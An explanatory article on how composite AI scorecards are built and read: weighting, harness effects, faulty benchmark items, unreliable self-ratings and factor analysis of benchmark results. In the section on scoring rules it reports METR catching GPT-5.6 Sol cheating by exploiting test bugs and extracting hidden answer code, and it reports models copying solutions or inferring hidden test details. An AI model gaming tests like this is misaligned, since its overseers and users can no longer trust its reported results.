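# Composite scorecards for AI systems: combining reasoning, creativity, knowledge, efficiency and safety in one number

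## What a composite AI scorecard is and what it is used for

A composite scorecard for AI systems combines a system's results on several tests, usually grouped under broad qualities such as reasoning, knowledge or safety, into one number. This number can summarise how the system performed on those tests, but it is not enough to establish that the system is safe, or to decide which system to buy when the intended use has not been specified.

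### From test items to one figure

The smallest part of a scorecard is the item, a single question or task. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring the answers, and a dimension is the quality that the scorecard's builder claims to rate with one or more benchmarks. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports that claim, for example whether a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark reflects reasoning rather than memory of published answers. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) describes a Stanford leaderboard that rates each of five abilities with a single benchmark, so its "reasoning" score is accuracy on 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

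Benchmarks come in different units. One yields a share of correct answers, another a grade from 1 to 10. Normalisation converts them to a common scale, often 0 to 1; Xu and colleagues did this for a dialogue benchmark by mapping grade 1 to 0 and grade 10 to 1. The builder then multiplies each normalised score by a weight, which sets how much it counts, and adds up the results. With weights that sum to 1:

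composite score = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

An invented example has two systems and two benchmarks, one with 50 reasoning items and the other with writing tasks that judges grade from 1 to 10.

| | Reasoning | Writing | Composite, equal weights | Composite, 60% reasoning | Composite, 60% writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 of 50 = 0.80 | grade 5.5 = 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
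| System B | 30 of 50 = 0.60 | grade 7.3 = 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Systems A and B tie under equal weights. A ranks higher if reasoning gets more weight, and B does if writing gets more. A's good reasoning makes up for its mediocre writing, an effect called compensation. A builder who does not want this can set a minimum score, or floor, on one dimension. A floor of 0.55 on writing would rule A out regardless of its reasoning score.

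A profile, the alternative to a composite, lists the separate scores side by side without a total. It takes longer to read but keeps the information that a total loses. In the 2025 table of Xu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first of 22 models with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of a high score in olympiad-level mathematics. Other models led on four of the five benchmarks. Palmyra-X-004, from the company Writer, led on following instructions but ranked ninth overall, so a buyer who cared about that skill could have overlooked it by reading only the total.

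Even a single score in a profile often doesn't show which part of a benchmark it covers or how it was calculated. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every published score be reported with five levels of detail: the family of related benchmarks, the composite (if any) that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as algebra) and the metric, or scoring rule. In the paper's example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem selection.

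### Models and systems

A score applies to whatever the testers ran, which is rarely a model alone. A language model takes in text and produces text. A system is the model together with its settings, instructions, tools and safeguards. A test also uses a harness, the software that presents test items to the model, gives it tools and manages its memory.

*When Agents Fail* (2026) compares four harnesses for AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Each harness ran the same three models on six benchmarks. OpenCode won 72% of its comparisons with the other harnesses, and DeepAgents won 35%. The ranking also depended on the model. Codex CLI came last of the four with MiniMax M3 and first with Qwen3.6 35B-A3B. These win rates count a tie as half a win and don't measure how large the differences were, and each harness's rate with a given model comes from only 18 comparisons.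 Still, a scorecard that lists only the model's name beside a score omits the harness, which can change the ranking.

One way to compare models more fairly is to hold everything around them constant. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) evaluated models rather than whole systems. They gave every model the same simple prompts, because details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%. Liang and colleagues concede that a model that does poorly under their prompts may do well under others. Customers also get a whole system, which already includes someone's prompts.

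### Four uses, and the evidence that each needs

People use composite scores to track progress over time, rank systems, choose a system for a job, and certify that a system is acceptable. The same composite can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, because validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to the benchmark itself. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from this premise.

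Tracking progress requires tests that stay the same and remain hard enough to show improvement. These requirements conflict, because once systems score near the top of a benchmark, its maintainers bring in harder tests, and the old and new totals then measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which documents a widely quoted index, lists six versions between September and November 2026. A trend line across such versions is sound only if someone has rescored the older systems on the newer tests or linked the scales in some other way.

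To rank AI systems fairly, a scorecard must test them all under the same conditions, and the gaps between their scores must be larger than the noise. The top five models in Xu and colleagues' table are within 0.026 of one another. For one of them, DeepSeek v3, they measured 0.688 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro, while the benchmark's own leaderboard lists 0.759. If someone building a scorecard used the higher figure for that model and left the rest of the table unchanged, its mean would rise by 0.014, enough to move it from third place to level with the leader. Such disagreements are common. Where several organisations had published results for the same model and metric, Reuel and colleagues found that the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

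For a buyer choosing a system for a particular job, the average over many tasks matters less than results on tasks like the buyer's own. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that an aggregate score can also be uninformative or misleading for a deployment decision when benchmarks become too easy, their content goes out of date, or test items leak into training data. It proposes releasing results item by item, so that others can check which items separate the systems and why.

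Local evidence has limits too. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* gives an example in which a developer reports a score on questions that come with the source text, and a firm runs its own study of memos that staff review. Both results can be sound without combining into a single inference. The firm's study might support using the system for one type of request, provided that somebody always reviews the output, and count against using it for another. It might not show what happens when the firm changes how the system retrieves documents, and it would not establish what the underlying model can do in general. For this use, then, a composite can at best help draw up a shortlist.

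Certification requires the strongest evidence of any use of a scorecard, and it is the use for which averaging is least suitable. On six risk tests scored from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, one system might score 10 on five tests and 90 on the sixth, for an average of about 23, while another scores 25 on all six. The average ranks the first system as safer, although that system fails one test badly. Nobody should accept that trade if the sixth test concerns help with a biological weapon. Certification therefore needs a separate minimum safety standard for each serious hazard, and evidence about the system with its safeguards in place.

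It also needs more than benchmarks. NIST, the US standards institute, says in draft guidance that automated benchmark tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", though they are useful to organisations short of time or expertise. In a pilot, NIST (2025) combined model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field testing, using both the judgements of expert annotators and the perceptions of human testers. Its "measurement trees" combine these different kinds of data in one summary. NIST considers the technique very promising, but that is not enough to justify basing certificates on it.

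A certificate can also become outdated. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which uses automated driving as its example, notes that users, environments and failure modes all change after deployment. It recommends asking what claim a measurement supports, under which conditions and on what assumptions, before asking what score the system reached. This advice also applies to the other three uses, but a wrong answer does the most harm in certification.

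### Where composite scores come from

Composites come from economics and public policy. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) adopted a definition in which the parts of a composite indicator have no common unit and no obvious weighting. In 2008 the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook for people who build such indicators to compare countries. One review had already counted more than 160 of them. According to the handbook, a composite can summarise a many-sided reality, is easier for the public to interpret than many separate indicators, and can show progress over time. But a poorly built composite may mislead, invite simplistic conclusions and hide serious failings in some dimensions. Builders may also leave out whatever is hard to measure, and the choice of weights can become a political dispute.

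The European Commission handbook describes a dispute over whether to build composites at all, but does not try to settle it. "Aggregators" value a single number because it attracts attention and, they believe, captures something real, while "non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. Gross domestic product also combines very different things, but prices supply its weights and economic theory supports them. An AI scorecard has no market prices to set the weight of safety relative to reasoning. Under the handbook's standard, a composite is justified by its fitness for a stated purpose and its acceptance among peers. The handbook's ten recommended steps begin with defining what to measure and include testing whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices.

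Language-model researchers began ranking systems by their average test scores in the late 2010s. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced *GLUE*, a set of nine tests of English language understanding. Its website showed the score on each test and ranked systems by the plain average. By July 2019 the best average was 88.4, above an estimated 87.1 for human non-experts. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, which had eight harder tasks and kept the single number. They weighted all tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for doing otherwise. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticised researchers for treating such averages, drawn from a particular collection of English tasks, as a general marker of progress.

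Liang and colleagues at Stanford designed HELM, a 2022 project, to keep more of the profile. It covered 16 core scenarios (types of task in a given subject area and language) and seven kinds of metric, including accuracy, fairness, toxicity and efficiency. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible combinations to keep trade-offs visible. HELM still ranked models by a single number, the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged over scenarios. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) compares it to a Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. Xu and colleagues later replaced it with the mean score, because a win rate depends on which other models are in the table and because tiny differences in score can change the ranking. According to Stanford CRFM's project documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*,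 HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, although the team still lists official leaderboards there.

The indices in use now are of four kinds:

- a weighted average of benchmark scores, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations;
- a statistical estimate of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rests on the method in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where an S-shaped curve links a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty to the score;
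- an average of risk tests, such as the Risk Index that the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced, with six tests and a scale on which lower is safer;
- a panel of expert grades, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which reviewers grade the companies that build the systems.

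## Checking what a percentage stands for

Suppose that a company advertises its AI system with this card, and nothing more:

| Reasoning | Creativity | Knowledge | Efficiency | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 87% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 92.2% |

The overall figure equals the mean of the five scores, (92 + 87 + 95 + 89 + 98) ÷ 5 = 92.2. A reader can't work out anything else from the card. Even equal weighting is only the most likely explanation, because weights of 35% for creativity, 25% for knowledge, 20% each for reasoning and safety, and 0% for efficiency would also give 92.2.

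The five scores are also unclear. "Safety 98%" might mean that the system refused 98 of 100 dangerous requests, or that 98% of its answers to ordinary users were harmless, which would leave 20,000 harmful answers in every million.

### What the percentage may be

Scorecards print at least seven different things with a percent sign.

| Kind of figure | What 50% means | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|
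| Share of items passed | Correct answers on half the items | An estimate of success on similar items under the same conditions |
| Share of rubric points (points on a marking scheme) | Half the points, possibly without one usable answer | A claim about how much of the required content the answers contained |
| Win rate against rivals | Level with the field | A ranking among those rivals |
| Rescaled Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons) | Halfway between two endpoints that the builder chose | A ranking, but no claim about how often the system succeeds |
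| Share of a human baseline | Half the baseline | A comparison with the particular people who set it |
| Expert grade | The middle of the grading scale | The opinion of those experts about what they saw |
| A chatbot's rating of itself | Nothing definite | No claim about performance |

A score of 50% can be poor or excellent, depending on the test. A system that guesses at random gets about 50% on a test with two options per question and about 25% on a test with four. A common correction for guessing is (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), which turns a score of 50% into 0 on the two-option test and 0.33 on the four-option test.

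Guessing hardly helps on FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The model must submit a short program that returns the answer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 31% of the hardest group, Tier 4, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described this as a substantial jump over the previous best of 19%. A score of 50% would have been extraordinary then, but in June 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 88% on a corrected edition of Tier 4.

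A typical person may score well below 100% on a benchmark that uses a human baseline. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar 2D games without instructions, compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that humans can solve all of the games and that the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%, so a score of 50% is about as good as an average tester's.

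A rubric score can hide an important failure. A contract summary that earns nine of ten points but gives the wrong termination date scores 90%, even though the client can't use it.

Some scores don't convert to a meaningful percentage. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) draws tasks from 18 benchmarks to study how well AI agents manage their time. Eleven of the benchmarks have a pass/fail rule. Scores on two others, ALE-Bench and YC-Bench, have no common range across tasks, so *AgentTime* compares them only within a task. A scorecard builder would have to invent endpoints to put these scores on a 0–100 scale.

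### How the rules of a test move the score

In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Both came from the benchmark's semi-private games, but with different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it selected. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for its models, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

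The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. That difference explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 98.6% in the other, the Provider Adapter. With effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

Such a difference easily leads to a false comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, a comparison TNW had also made in its own launch coverage. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

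Sol's score was just as sensitive. In July, it rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and condensed histories. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

Both harnesses are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its maker provides. The Provider Adapter result is probably more relevant to a buyer who will use Astra with those features.

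The scoring rule can matter even more. METR, a non-profit research group, estimates a model's "time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains this as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

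| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. A scorecard would also have to convert the time horizon into a percentage. If a builder set 270 hours as 100%, Sol would get 4%, 26% or 100% from the same runs, depending on which figure the builder used.

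METR's standard rule suits a buyer who wants finished work, because a solution that fools the checker is useless. But the rule may understate ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

Less obvious rules also affect scores. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, or 13%, in each of two runs. It didn't solve all the same problems both times, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight at least once, or 17%. Both percentages are correct, but the higher one is based on two attempts at each problem.

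Technical failures can also count as wrong answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes three Tier 4 problems that Google's Gemini 3 Pro never completed because its connection kept failing, even after at least ten retries. Epoch marked them as incorrect and gave the model 19%. If the model had solved all three, it would have scored 25%.

A percentage also depends on which items it covers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch found that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% overall, with 18% on the problems OpenAI could see and 50% on the withheld ones. This is the opposite of what one would expect if access had inflated the score, although the groups are small and may differ in difficulty.

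### Faulty items and the ceiling below 100%

Some benchmark items count correct answers as wrong. If 10% of the items have this fault, a system that answers every item correctly scores 90%, and one that correctly answers 80% of the sound items scores 72%. The faults shrink the gap between the two systems from 20 points to 18, and the better system's missing 10 points look like a weakness in that system.

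SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from public Python projects, and a model passes when its changes to the code pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, so 16% is a minimum.

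Many of the faulty tests checked for details that weren't in the problem description. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it used any other name.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems out of FrontierMath's original 350 across all tiers.

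| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Faulty items | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems | about 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | all 731 with an automatic filter, then 286 closely | 200 by an agent-assisted review, 249 by engineers | 27% or 34%; OpenAI estimates about 30% |
| FrontierMath | the original 350 problems | 147 | 42% |

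If all 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were impossible, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, only 2.7 percentage points lower.

But a score above such a ceiling can be a warning sign that the model has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model used information from the project's release notes to identify a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their original solutions.

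SWE-bench Pro shows that faults can raise scores too. The best models passed 80.3% of its public tasks, although only about 70% of the tasks were sound. Some of the faulty tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete solutions. Engineers in OpenAI's audit chose weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Copying may also have raised scores. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

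Epoch AI reported that correcting the items in FrontierMath raised all models' scores but left the ranking much the same. The old percentages were therefore too low, although the old ranking was mostly sound. The ranking may not be sound on a benchmark where some models have memorised more answers than others.

### When a model rates itself

Anyone can produce a card like the one above by asking a chatbot to rate itself on five qualities. The answer will look like test results, but models are bad at judging their own success.

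*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then gave them the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate. *Blind Spots* (2026) found the same with tasks that models carry out through a command line, where predictions exceeded results by 13 to 41 percentage points.

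Reviewing finished work doesn't solve the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Mean predicted success | Actual success | Actual success plus 30 points for faulty tasks |
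|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 57% |

The last column allows generously for the faults OpenAI later found in this benchmark. It is calculated as if 30% of the tasks were faulty and the tests rejected a correct solution to every one of them. The predictions are still too high, though only by four points for Claude Opus 4.5.

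The estimates were also bad at separating good solutions from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues found that these reviews scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that asking models to rate their skill from a description of a task was a comparatively unreliable way to predict how well they would do. There is even less reason to trust a model's rating of its own "reasoning" or "creativity", because those terms are vaguer than a description of a specific task.

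Self-ratings of behaviour, including safety, do no better. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in certain ways. The correlation with their measured behaviour was 0.04 when they saw only an abstract description and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers supplied a record of a model's past behaviour, another model made more accurate predictions from it than the model itself did. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' answers to a questionnaire about themselves with human ratings of their behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.09.

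However, some evidence suggests that models' self-reports can predict how they behave. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that, across 12 models and 38 tasks, a model's statements about its ability and the effort required predicted correct answers better than its stated confidence did. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' answers to detailed questions could predict some of their behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, this link disappeared when the questions and the behavioural test took place in separate sessions.

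So self-reports can contain information, but the researchers could establish this only by testing the models and comparing the results with the models' predictions. A self-rating without a test is not an evaluation result, because the system answered no test items and no wrong answer could have lowered the figure. Once someone runs the test, its score is the result, and the self-rating is useful only for studying how well the system predicts its own performance.

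### A provenance test for any score

These eight questions establish where a score came from. They apply separately to every figure on a scorecard.

1. What did the tester run? The answer should describe the whole system, including the model's version.
2. On which items? This means the benchmark's edition, the part used and the number of items, along with any known faults and whether the developer could have seen the answers.
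3. Under which harness? Any rival on the same scorecard should have had the same one, or a clear label saying otherwise.
4. Who or what scored the answers, and by what rule? If a language model did the grading, it shouldn't have graded its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight models in a medical study favoured their own answers, ranking them 1.22 places higher on average than outside models did.
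5. Against what baseline? Depending on the kind of percentage, this could be the score from guessing, a described group of people or a list of rivals. The highest score that a perfect system could reach belongs here too.
6. With how many trials? The answer should also say whether the figure is an average or the best of several attempts, and how the tester counted technical failures. Sampling error, the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of items, is a matter for the later check of the ranking.
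7. When? Both the model and the benchmark may have changed since.
8. Where are the data? An outsider needs the individual answers and grades to check the score, or at least access to someone independent who has them.

Published results rarely include everything needed to interpret a percentage. For Astra's 62.7%, ARC Prize names the model, effort setting, games, harness and human baseline, and links to the testing code. But it calls the figure the best observed score without saying how many runs there were, and outsiders can't inspect the semi-private games. A reader can still tell what the number means and what remains uncertain.

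The company's card answers none of the eight questions for any of its five scores:

- It doesn't identify the version of the system that the company tested, or its settings.
- It names no benchmark, so nobody can look for faulty or leaked items. If the 95% for knowledge came from a benchmark with a ceiling of 90%, it would be evidence of memorised answers or weak tests.
- The harness is unknown, which could account for tens of points.
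- There is no scorer. A chatbot may have made up all five figures.
- Without a baseline, 87% for creativity could be a win rate against weak rivals or a grade from a panel of novelists.
- Each figure could be the best of any number of attempts.
- An undated card may describe a system that the company has since replaced.
- It gives no data with which to check any of this.

The 92.2% should therefore not influence a decision. If the company can supply the answers, an improved report should include them beside the scores. Otherwise, the buyer will have to test the system or find someone else who has.

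## Deciding how many separate abilities to score

The company's card rated five qualities, but nothing on it showed that AI systems differ in five separate ways. If systems that do well on a reasoning test almost always do well on a knowledge test too, the two scores largely repeat each other, and an average counts the same thing twice. If the scores are mostly unrelated, an average hides a difference that may matter to a buyer. Someone building a scorecard needs results from many systems on many benchmarks to find out which is the case.

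### Correlation between benchmarks

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rank correlation uses only the order of the systems. Suppose five models take a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark. If the models rank in the same order on both, the rank correlation is 1. If the first and second models swap places in coding, and so do the fourth and fifth, the correlation is 0.8. If the best model in maths comes third in coding and the two behind it each move up a place, the correlation is 0.7.

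The main argument for a single ability score is that models rank similarly on different kinds of benchmarks. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A maths benchmark therefore predicts how models rank in coding nearly as well as how they rank on another maths benchmark. The individual correlations are rough, since some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, so the argument rests on the overall pattern.

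### Principal component analysis

Correlations describe two benchmarks at a time. Principal component analysis looks for a few weighted sums that capture most of the differences between models across all the benchmarks. It works like this:

1. Put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale the columns so that they all have the same average and spread.
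3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
4. Among the weighted sums that are uncorrelated with the first component, find the one that varies most. This is the second component, and the process can continue from there.
5. Run the same analysis on random numbers in a table of the same shape, and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

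The last step matters because some weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, always explains the most variance (the total variation in scores), even in meaningless data. With two benchmarks, its share of the variance is (1 + correlation) ÷ 2. A correlation of 0.68 gives 84%, but a correlation of 0 already gives 50%. With five unrelated benchmarks the starting point is 20%, so a share of variance means little without the number of benchmarks.

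A general factor is a large first component on which all the benchmarks have positive weights. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one in an analysis of benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI filled gaps in the table of scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

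The second component was only borderline when compared with random data. These benchmarks had the largest weights on it:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
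| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at acting through software, and worse at vision and advanced maths, than expected from its general level. Epoch AI nicknamed the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

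### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table, but a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may not have a single benchmark in common. Item response theory gets around this by estimating the ability of each system and the difficulty of each item together. Its usual formula is:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P(pass) is the probability that a system passes an item, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. If ability is 3, difficulty is 1 and a is 1, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. Raising a to 2 increases the probability to 0.98.

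The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this formula with whole benchmarks instead of single items, and benchmark scores instead of the probability of a pass. Epoch AI calls this "stitching" benchmarks together. Suppose a = 1, and an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark while a newer model scores 88%. The old model is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and the newer model is two units above it, so they are three units apart. If the newer model then scores 12% on a harder benchmark and a third model scores 50%, the third model is two units above the newer model and five above the old one, although the old and third models never took the same test. The actual calculation fits all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations at once.

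ECI units have no natural zero or size. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. New results can change the scores of old models because they change the whole fit. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in a later Epoch AI table. A scorecard should therefore take all its ECI values from the same edition.

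In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra first on the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions, so the frontier is probably a little higher now. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

### What a gap of ten points means

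Ten points on the ECI can mean a large difference in a benchmark score or almost none. It depends on the benchmark's difficulty and discrimination, as these invented benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Model at 145 | Model at 155 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 150, a = 0.1 per ECI point | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Difficulty 150, a = 0.3 per ECI point | 18% | 82% | 64 points |
| Difficulty 120, a = 0.1 per ECI point | 92% | 97% | 5 points |

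GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%. Their ECI scores in Epoch AI's table are 150.3 and 155.1, so a gap of about five ECI points went with a gain of 18 percentage points. A logistic curve through these two results predicts about 62% for a model ten ECI points above GPT-5 Pro. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two models, and it wouldn't carry over to an easier benchmark.

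A gap of one point means very little. The same table gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 scores 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, both well inside that interval. Some older models have much wider intervals. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small model from 2023, scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

### Release dates and model size

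A table that includes models released years apart will show high correlations even between tests of quite different skills, because such models differ on almost everything. GPT-2, from 2019, would score lower than any leading model of 2025 on nearly any test. Epoch AI gives this warning about its own figures.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) measures how much of the general factor comes from models improving over time. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 of the models had scores on all five benchmarks in the main analysis. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in those five. When he repeated the analysis using only how far each model scored above or below each benchmark's trend by release date, the share fell to 77%. That is still far above the 20% expected from five unrelated benchmarks, so progress over time explains only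 part of the general factor.

Krakauer also compared models from the same period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those from April to September 2024. He thinks the general factor weakened because companies began to specialise. This may be right, but he had only seven models in each period. The correlations could also have fallen because the later models were closer together in ability, or because some of the benchmarks were getting too easy to separate them. None of the further components Krakauer could test was larger than chance would produce. He describes the evidence for a second dimension as suggestive.

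His claim that models trade one ability for another is weaker. After removing the general factor, he found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that gains in knowledge, for example, reduce coding ability. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces a mean correlation of about −0.25.

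Model size could be another hidden cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to stand in for the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). A statistical model that accounted for size separately fitted the data better and no longer contained this factor. The finding matters less to someone who only wants to rank models than to someone who wants to know what the factor is, because being better at most things counts in a ranking whether or not size is the cause.

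### A pattern among models

A general factor describes how a group of models differ from one another, so it doesn't show that any single model has one faculty that produces all its scores. Krakauer takes this distinction from the study of human intelligence, where psychologists agree that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but still disagree about why.

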